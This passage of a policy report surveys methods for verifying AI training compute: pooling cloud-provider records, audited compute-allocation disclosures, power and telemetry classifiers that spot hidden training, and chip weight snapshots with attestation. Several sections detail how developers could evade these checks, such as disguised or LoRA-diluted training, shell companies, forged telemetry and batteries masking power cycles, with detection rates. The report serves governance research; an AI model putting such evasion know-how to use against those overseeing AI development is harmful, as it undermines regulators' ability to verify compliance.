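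Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes it impractical to split a training run among providers to stay below it. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This argument does not apply to the European threshold, which the largest models passed some time ago.

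In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose combining providers' records to catch training runs split across providers. They consider developers that train at one provider, save a checkpoint and continue at the next, and developers that train copies of a model at several providers at once and regularly combine the updates. A developer might also disguise its training, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that the run looks like a service for the public.

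In Seferis and Fist's method, each provider first checks a customer's job against limits on total FLOP, FLOP per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total FLOP has to be far below the legal threshold, because a run split into smaller jobs can still exceed the threshold in total. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

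Providers then report these jobs to each other or to a central body, which adds up each customer's jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. Inspectors investigate if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a leading model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist do not try to stop slower runs, because rivals would have overtaken a model trained that slowly by the time it was ready.

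This speed test could produce many false alarms. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP a second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s. With the European threshold of 10^25, the test would flag any customer with about 110 or more. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections on the grounds that only a few companies can afford to train leading models, but far more companies can rent 110 chips. A regulator using the European figure would probably need a higher speed limit, which would make it easier for a developer to avoid detection by training slowly.

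The method also depends on good know-your-customer checks. It adds up each identified customer's jobs, so a developer that rented through several shell companies would escape detection unless providers traced the companies to their common owner. If the checks work, a run done in successive stages at different providers should be fairly easy to find, because moving a run between providers does not reduce the compute it needs.

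Copies trained at the same time are harder to detect. In ordinary training, the copies exchange updates roughly as large as the model at every step. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so exchanging that amount at each of the 1.2 million planned steps would total roughly 970 petabytes. Seferis and Fist cite newer methods that combine updates much less often and cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. The remaining 1.9 petabytes would still be about thirty times the size of Llama's training text, and a provider that meters traffic could notice it.

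How long this will remain true is uncertain. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that used only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion weights. They expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which would make them recognisable, but some newer methods send the updates in portions, which could make the pattern harder to recognise. Their method fails if copies can train with almost no communication. This might be possible by training the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model separately and joining them at the end, but researchers have so far tried this only on a much smaller scale. Seferis and Fist based their method on assumptions about what providers can record, and did not test it on real records.

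Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that methods needing little communication increase the risk of structuring and make training harder to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, recommends countermeasures.

### When the provider is not independent

A provider's record is valuable when the provider has no reason to lie for the developer, but the largest developers' providers often have one. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Meta also supplies its own computing power. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. They warned that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when the AI advances quickly.

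A record from a partner is still better than none, because two companies would have to falsify their accounts consistently, more employees would know, and a large cloud company would risk its reputation with its other customers. When the developer owns the data centre, however, the operator's record is no more independent than the developer's other figures. Heim and colleagues suggest closer outside scrutiny of such arrangements and protection for whistleblowers. In the longer term, they propose rules to keep providers independent of their customers, possibly with operating licences that depend on compliance.

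Regulators can get some outside evidence about companies that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters from public announcements, compulsory disclosures and reports of big sales by chip vendors. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

A chip count gives a ceiling on training compute, but the ceiling is too high to be useful. At their peak 16-bit speed, 350,000 H100s could perform 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 270 times the European threshold. Even if every figure in the count were correct, a company with that many chips could carry out many large undeclared runs without exceeding the ceiling. The verifier would also need to know how the company had used the chips.

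### Providers outside Europe

European regulators face the further difficulty that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. To obtain records from these centres, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for records and submit them as proof of compliance. The providers would have no duty to cooperate.

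A voluntary scheme would mainly help honest developers. A dishonest one could decline to take part, or submit the records of two providers and leave out a third. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking the developer for a complete list of its providers and having each provider send its records directly to the regulator. The developer could still leave a provider off the list, but that would be a specific false statement, which an invoice or a whistleblower could expose.

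Heim and colleagues propose that allied governments divide the work. An American cloud provider would report on a customer to the government of the country where the customer is based, and that government and the US government would share some of the information. This would probably suit the EU for European developers, but many of the developers it regulates are American. Countries that do not trust each other would find this exchange harder, since each would worry that the other was using the records to spy on its companies.

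### Logging every workload

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, proposed that developers account for all their compute, whether rented or owned. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that nearly any deliberate slowdown of AI development needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise obey the limits on the chips that auditors see and ignore them elsewhere. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how the accounts might work.

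The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the chip type, the number of chip-hours, the period and the person or account responsible. For research and development jobs, including training, the company would also record the code and datasets, any further jobs started, and any AI agent that launched the job. For jobs that serve customers, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results were later used for training.

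The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and use AI systems and human reviewers together to sort the jobs by purpose. The most important distinction is between "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, running experiments to improve algorithms, and preparing data. The company would also estimate how much compute had been idle because hardware was broken, kept as a spare, or new and not yet in use.

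Next, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that has not slowed down uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and development, 19 per cent to serve customers, 4 per cent to screen for misuse and 4 per cent for other research, while 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training, so the total share for capabilities is 66 per cent. After a substantial slowdown, this share falls to 20 per cent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

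An outside auditor would check each disclosure. The disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry serious legal liability.

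Random selection makes it risky to mislabel capabilities work. In the slowed-down example, 11 per cent of all compute goes to non-capabilities research. Suppose that one of those eleven points is really capabilities work. The chance that at least one of 30 random picks lands on it is 1 − (10/11)^30, or about 94 per cent. But reviewers also have to recognise the work, and if they spotted only one mislabelled project in five, the chance of detection would fall to about 42 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and that many cases are borderline.

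Sampling the log also cannot reveal a job that the company never logged. Lifland therefore separates checking that the visible compute was used as claimed from checking that the company has no hidden compute. Cloud providers could help with the second check, because auditors could compare the rented chip-hours in the log with the providers' bills. For chips the company owns, the auditors would need an independent inventory. They would also have to check the idle category, because a company could pass off a large secret run as idle time. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for ninety days, 7 per cent of the compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

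The published totals would not show the size of a particular run, because capabilities work includes experiments as well as training. An auditor with access to the log could add up the entries for the run, including reinforcement learning and abandoned branches. The log would also list the datasets, which a cloud provider's records do not, but the developer would have written those entries itself.

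Dean and Larsen consider the basic version "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They also expect some errors without deliberate lying, for example when staff classify borderline projects in the company's favour or use outside compute that the log does not cover. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not the result of a trial audit. In a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

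An error of 6 per cent would matter little when checking a large slowdown. If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported a 20 per cent share for capabilities might really be at 26 per cent, still far below the original 66 per cent. The same error would matter a great deal when looking for undeclared runs. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent of ninety days' compute at the 16-bit peak is about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the European threshold.

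## Power and telemetry measurements that show whether chips are training

A cloud provider's bill shows that a customer rented chips, and a job log records what the customer says the chips were doing. Neither shows whether a chip listed as serving a model to users was in fact training one. A verifier can check by measuring the chip's power draw and a few other physical quantities, because training uses a chip differently from most other work. In experiments published in 2026, researchers could usually identify training on single chips and small machines. Nobody has yet published a test on a large cluster.

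### Why training leaves a physical trace

Running a finished model, called inference, uses only the forward pass, the calculation that turns input into predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, and then an update that applies the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A developer can slow training down or spread it out, but cannot train a model in the usual way without the backward pass.

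The stages of training repeat, so power use follows a regular pattern. The update stage mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly. On a cluster, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, often about once a second. Inference for customers is less regular, because requests arrive at random and vary in length. Memory use tends to climb at the start of a training job, as the software makes room for its calculations, and then level off.

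A verifier has to track how a chip's readings change over time, because a single snapshot is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how much arithmetic a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

### The chip's own readings

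NVIDIA chips report routine readings, known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them, taken once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting the readings does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no code, weights or training data. In a cloud, the provider could collect them.

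The experiment covered 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre ones, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

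Rahman and Tajdari divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees (400 in this case), to label each window as training or not. On runs left out of the fitting, 98.2 per cent of the labels were correct. The classifier identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training. When the researchers fitted it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, using undisguised work, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent every time.

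Disguised training is harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to hide training, then refitted the classifier with examples of them. Some disguises interrupted or slowed the training, while others reduced its memory use, mixed it with inference, imitated a different kind of program or spread the work across several chips. Some worked very well at first, and one escaped detection completely. The classifier caught every example of a disguise once its fitting data included that disguise.

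A regulator cannot expect to have examples of every disguise in advance. Rahman and Tajdari therefore grouped the disguises into 20 families and left out one family at a time, fitting the classifier on the rest. Across 18 of the families, it identified an average of 95.2 per cent of the disguised training in the family left out. The other two families were designed by an evader who could inspect the classifier's inner workings, and it identified 87 and 43 per cent of the training in those. The average across all 20 families was 92.2 per cent.

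The disguise with the 43 per cent detection rate used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a finished model by training a small set of additional weights, and diluted it with a lot of inference. Developers can use LoRA to specialise a model, but they don't use it to build a large model from scratch. The result is therefore more worrying for a regulator looking for secret modifications than for one looking for a secret pre-training run.

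Spreading training over several chips did not help the evader much. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised multi-chip training, probably because chips that train together have to exchange data, which the evader must also hide. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, while large runs use thousands, connected by other kinds of network.

### How many false alarms

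A false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent is high when very few jobs are secret training. If a verifier checked one 30-second window from each of 10,000 genuine inference jobs, the classifier would flag about 306 of them. If ten more jobs were secret training and the classifier caught them all, only about one alarm in 32 would be real. This assumes that inference triggers false alarms as often as the other non-training work in the experiment.

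Longer monitoring makes a false alarm more likely, because the rate applies to each window, not to each job. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds, so if the errors were independent, about 98 per cent of honest hour-long jobs would trigger at least one alarm. The true share should be lower because errors probably cluster, since a job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next.

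A verifier could act only when the classifier flags most of a job's windows over several hours. This would remove scattered errors, but honest jobs that always look like training would still be flagged, and a dishonest developer could still do some training in short bursts. The verifier can also adjust how much evidence the classifier needs before it flags a window. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would prefer not to bother its customers. Either way, an alarm is only a reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

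### A probe that the verifier owns

A developer that owns its chips also controls the software that reports their telemetry, so it could invent readings or replay old ones from an honest job while the chips train a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the developer cannot do this, which would require tamper-resistant readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by measuring the chip from outside. They clamped a Rogowski probe, which senses changes in electric current through their magnetic field, around the cables that power an NVIDIA H200. The verifier would own the probe, so the measurement would not pass through the developer's chip or software.

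The probe measured the current about ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of undisguised work. They ran 17 openly available language models, with between 4 and 21 billion weights, ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI states, including an idle chip. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it had not been fitted on. The update was the most recognisable part of training. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with only one in every 256 measurements, so a verifier might manage with much slower equipment.

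Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it without examples of that disguise. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, again a diluted form of LoRA. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent, but the rule produced some false alarms on recordings not used to tune it. Gargiulo and Kulp reported the effect on speed for four models, where the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the full model.

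The probe solves the problem of forged readings, but inspectors would need access to the building to install it, protect it from tampering and probably monitor it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores signals based on a chip's timing and memory behaviour that could remain useful when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

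A classifier can also misclassify honest work that differs from the examples it was fitted to. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One, whose examples included disguised training, classified every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4 per cent of windows but completely missed one hidden training run. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which error to expect.

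Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of training. The verifier first records the chip doing the developer's declared work, and a program then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared text generation. The program caught them all, typically after three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest use, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and generated text for only about half an hour. It raised no false alarms during that half hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 alarms a day across 100,000 chips. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but the calculation suggests that a verifier would need a much lower rate or would have to monitor only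 a sample of the chips.

The method depends on the reference recordings. If they omit an honest type of work, the program raises constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, so the verifier soon notices the mistake. The greater danger is that the developer trains a model while the verifier is recording. Kimpson found that when training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the program stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled honest work, and it raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the program with training they had arranged themselves. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since the program flagged ordinary non-AI computing too.

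### One meter for a whole data centre

Because attaching probes to 100,000 chips would be a large undertaking, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one meter on a building's electricity supply could detect training. Chips that train together calculate and pause at the same moments, so their changes in power add up, while the fluctuations of many independent inference jobs partly cancel out. The researchers' program searches the meter's readings for a regular cycle and tracks it if its speed changes.

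Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they tested the program on simulated power traces in which one large job dominated the building's power use. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. A developer could try to hide training by making the cycle irregular. The most effective method of doing this escaped detection in 13 per cent of simulated runs after a full day, but in a small real training experiment it needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

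A developer could also hide the cycle with batteries that charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips calculate, so the verifier would need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. Data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Some work other than training, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, might also follow a regular cycle and cause a false alarm.

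The simulation searched for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the steps in a large training run may take longer. At 16 million tokens per step, the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about six seconds per step. Each step may contain faster cycles, and the program could search for slower ones by analysing longer stretches of data, but only measurements from a real cluster would show how well this works.

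### Why power cannot give the compute total

Even a perfect detector of training would not show how many FLOP a run used. The estimate from electricity use described earlier assumes a certain amount of energy per operation, and a dishonest developer can change the actual amount.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on NVIDIA A100 chips. The most energy-intensive operation, on 32-bit numbers, took about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, on 8-bit zeros. Even among operations on 16-bit numbers, energy use varied by a factor of two, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. A developer could therefore declare some work, do it with values that need little energy, and use the energy saved for hidden work without the meter showing anything unusual.

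Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work a developer could hide in this way from a verifier who knows the total energy and the number format of the declared work. They expressed this as a share of the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The upper limit was 116 per cent if the hidden work used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In a demonstration, they hid 41 per cent. They do not consider 8-bit numbers a practical way to pre-train a leading model, and the upper limit for hidden work in 16-bit numbers is 66 per cent.

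That limit is still too loose for a regulator. At their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 A100s could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 66 per cent of that is 1.6 × 10^25, above the European threshold. This assumes that results from single chips carry over to a cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test. They could lower the limit to about 6 per cent with several further checks and assumptions. The verifier would have to re-run the declared work and know the chips' clock speed at the time, but they say no verifier can currently establish that speed reliably.

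Power and telemetry measurements contain almost no information about which model is training or on what data. This protects the developer's secrets, but a declared run and an undeclared branch of it could produce nearly identical readings. A verifier might be able to estimate the number of training steps from the rhythm of the readings, but could not tell which checkpoint the run started from or how far the loss had fallen.

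These measurements also could not have confirmed Anthropic's delay, because the research that continued presumably included training smaller models. The verifier would have needed to know whether several thousand chips were training one large model together, which none of these experiments tested.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to say what counts as training, because the model generates its attempts at each task through inference, even though the purpose is training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating these attempts took roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and more than 90 per cent of the time for each training step. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter answers, it took 49 to 58 per cent. The paper also notes that developers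 generate the attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

Training and generation often run on separate chips. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, describes a reinforcement-learning run on 512 H200s, with half the machines training and the other half generating attempts. The division varies between runs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines for training and a larger group for generation.

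A perfect classifier would therefore label half of the chips in the Qwen-CUA run as doing inference. But those chips were running the model during training to generate its training data, and the counting rule recommended by Erben and colleagues would include that compute. If a law used this rule, a developer could exceed the legal threshold while the measurements showed much less training compute than the law would count.

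The chips that do the training might also be harder to recognise when updates are infrequent. The Qwen-CUA run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or roughly one every seven minutes. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, a complete update was the clearest sign of training, and every training recording contained at least one. A random five-second recording from the Qwen-CUA run would have only about a 1-in-86 chance of catching the start of an update. The backward passes between updates should still be visible, but none of the experiments described here included an ordinary reinforcement-learning run.

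The published accuracy figures are even less informative about chips that generate text. In Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings, the models processed prompts without generating text. Kimpson recorded text generation and found that it uses a chip differently from reading prompts, because memory speed limits it more than calculation speed. A classifier that separates prompt reading from training may not separate text generation from training as well.

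Generating text for reinforcement learning differs from serving customers in one way that a verifier might be able to measure. After each update, the training machines send new weights to the generating machines, so many chips would receive a large amount of data at about the same time. Nobody appears to have tested whether this is visible in telemetry. A developer could also save text that a model wrote for customers and train on it weeks later, and the chips' readings from when the text was written would not reveal this later use.

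## Logs and signed reports produced by the chips

Shavit's 2023 plan for random chip inspections would have each chip keep a record of the weights in its memory. These records would identify the model the chip is training, which power readings cannot do.

As of December 2026, no chipmaker appears to offer this feature. However, current data-centre chips can sign reports about their own identity and software, and the proposal depends on that ability.

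### How a chip would record its weights

Training software gives each chip a slice of the model's weights, called a shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which change at every update.

Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, should occasionally take a "weight snapshot". The firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the chip's shard of the model's weights to the host computer, and calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, of the shard. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer would keep the copy of the shard, and the verifier would receive only the hash. The firmware could store the hash in a part of the chip that no other software can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip would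 resume work only after the server confirmed receipt.

The chip must take snapshots of the weights at random times, because a developer who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just before it and restore the real ones afterwards. In Shavit's design, the firmware has a tiny chance of taking a snapshot at every tick of the chip's clock. A central server could choose the times instead, but the developer might delay the server's signal while swapping the weights.

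When inspectors later find a hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and the training transcript, which contains the ordered data, settings, random seeds and checkpoints needed to reproduce the run. Those inputs determine the shard almost exactly, so a false transcript should fail when the verifier re-runs parts of it. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, which keeps its data and weights secret.

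A genuine transcript would help verify all four kinds of claim. The verifier could work out the compute used, examine the data and see how many steps the run had completed. If the developer presented an old checkpoint as its latest, a more recent snapshot would reveal the newer one. An undeclared branch would leave hashes that match no declared run. The same should be true of chips that only generate text for reinforcement learning, because they also hold the model's weights. Shavit suggests that snapshots could similarly identify the model on a chip doing inference.

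The developer would need transcripts for its small experiments as well as its main run, because inspectors cannot tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from. A company that runs thousands of experiments would have to make each one reproducible and store the checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each for a large model, until the inspectors had finished with them.

Firmware must also find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests recording the region that the developer says contains the weights, together with the compiled program, so that the verifier can check the claim later. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, as Apple does with apps on its phones.

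These chips also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, which is a harder problem. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until researchers found one. The classifiers published in 2026 might reduce the number of exemptions, but even 5,000 exempt H100s could perform up to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the European threshold.

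### How many chips inspectors must examine

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because a single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Shavit calculates the number of chips to sample as follows:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × M))

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p: the desired probability of catching the run
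- q: the chance that one randomly chosen chip contains an incriminating snapshot
- H: the compute threshold, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP one chip can perform in a day at full speed
- T: the number of days the developer takes to perform H FLOP
- C: the number of chips the developer owns
- f: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- M: the length of the monitoring period, in days.

Dividing H by a × T gives the smallest number of chips that could do the work in the time, and dividing that by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that the chip took at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × M). Multiplying the two probabilities gives q. The chance that none of s sampled chips reveals the run is (1 − q)^s, and the inspectors choose s to make this small enough. The last factor, M ÷ T, reduces the number of chips to sample when a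 run lasts for several monitoring periods, because the inspectors get several chances to catch it.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At 10^15 FLOP a second, an H100 performs about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs at least 38,600 H100s. If the developer owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 38.6 per cent chance of having taken part. A chip that took part has a 95 per cent chance of having taken a snapshot during the run, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is about 36.7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run, inspectors must examine about 5 chips a month, or about 62 if the developer owns a million.

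Lowering the threshold increases the number of chips inspectors must examine, as does adding chips. With the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 62 chips a month from a developer that owned 100,000.

Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run is not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped before breaking the rule. The formula therefore assumes that the developer performs another H FLOP, during which the chips can take snapshots that count. In the example, inspectors who examine 5 chips a month have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a smaller chance of catching one of 1.2 × 10^26. Setting H to 5 × 10^25 extends the guarantee down to 10^26 but raises the monthly sample to about 11 chips. To catch a run before it crosses the threshold, Shavit suggests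 setting H lower still and sampling continuously.

Training slowly on fewer chips would do little to help a developer escape detection. Inspectors would be less likely to pick one of those chips in any given round, but the run would last through more rounds. Shavit found that even a run a hundred times longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Spreading the work over more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold incriminating ones.

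Frequent snapshots could slow down an honest developer's training run. Together, the 38,600 chips in the example would take one about every 22 seconds, and chips that train together may all have to wait while one is frozen. If each freeze lasted a second (an invented figure), the run would slow down by about 4.5 per cent. Taking a tenth as many snapshots would reduce this to less than half a per cent, but inspectors would then have to examine about 22 chips a month instead of 5. Most developers would probably be better off with fewer snapshots and more inspections.

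Snapshots could also help to confirm a pause like Anthropic's, since those from each sampled chip would have to match a smaller, declared experiment. If a company with 100,000 chips secretly used 20,000 of them to work on a large new model for ten days, inspectors who then examined about 17 chips would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from that work. They would not need to wait for the run to pass a threshold, because any work on such a model would break the promise to pause.

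Several companies might pool their chips for one forbidden run, perhaps on a government's orders, so that each company's share looked small. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling the whole world's chips as if they had one owner. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90 per cent probability, would require examining about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

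The estimate depends heavily on the number and speed of the chips. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 20 million chips would require about 464 inspectors. Faster chips also increase the work, because a run needs fewer of them and a random sample is less likely to include one. With 10 million chips at the speed of an H100, inspectors would have to examine only about 77,000 a year. Shavit's figure appears to cover only inspecting the chips. Checking the transcripts would take more staff and a good deal of computing.

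### A register of chips

Random sampling works only if inspectors have a complete list of the chips. If a developer trains on unlisted chips, inspectors will never pick one, however many they examine. About 3,900 unlisted H100s running at full speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.

Shavit therefore proposes an international register that records the owner of every data-centre AI chip. Governments would start at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the necessary type of chip. Monitors would count the chips leaving each plant and follow them through cutting and packaging. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its buyer, the register would link its unique number to that buyer, who would have to report any resale or loss.

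Inspections would also keep the register accurate. Inspectors would first check the serial number of each chip they had requested, to confirm that the developer still had it. They would then read the chip's stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They could do this at the data centre, or the developer could remove any storage that held secrets and send the server to a neutral site. A developer that failed to produce the chip would come under suspicion.

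*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a simpler first step, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips already there and install security cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, but the developer or its government has to let the inspectors in.

### The signed reports that chips already produce

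A verifier who reads a hash from a chip has to know that the chip is genuine and runs the logging firmware. The usual way to establish this is attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement about its identity and software. NVIDIA has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most developers train on) starting with the H100. The feature is mainly meant to assure cloud customers that their data is safe on somebody else's machine.

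*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how a GPU produces its report. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key, fixed permanently in the hardware, and a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret key with measurements of its firmware, which are essentially hashes, to make an attestation key that it uses to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's own root certificate, so anyone can check that the signature came from a real NVIDIA chip.

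*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the verifier then checks the report. The verifier confirms the certificates and the signature, then reads the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware from the report. It compares the measurements in the report with a file from NVIDIA that lists the measurements those versions should produce. If they all match, the verifier assumes that the GPU is in the expected state. The request for the report includes a random number that the GPU must repeat in its report, so a developer cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

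NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every item in the result. The main ones are the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements matched. Others show whether the GPU accepts only signed firmware when it starts, whether its debugging functions are on, and whether the certificates are valid. An optional item lists the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs, which might help a verifier work out how a cluster is wired. The list has no item for the number of FLOP performed, the data processed or the progress of a run.

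| What a verifier wants to know | Signed report from a current GPU | Weight snapshots, as Shavit proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine, and which one is it? | Yes | Inspectors check the serial number |
| What firmware does it run? | Yes | Needs attestation |
| Which model was it working on? | No | Yes, with the transcript |
| How much compute and what data went into the run? | No | Yes, with the transcript |
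| Does the developer have other chips? | No | No, needs the register |

Attestation could be more useful if it also covered the training program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for a "confidential virtual machine", a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The main processor signs a measurement of the software loaded when the area starts, and each GPU adds its own report. On machines with several GPUs, the system also encrypts the links between them. This support for several GPUs is recent, since Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still described it as a future feature. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a technical guide from NVIDIA, also covers attestation of network cards and of the switch chip in NVIDIA's newest GPU links. A verifier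 might eventually be able to collect signed reports from most of the important parts of a cluster.

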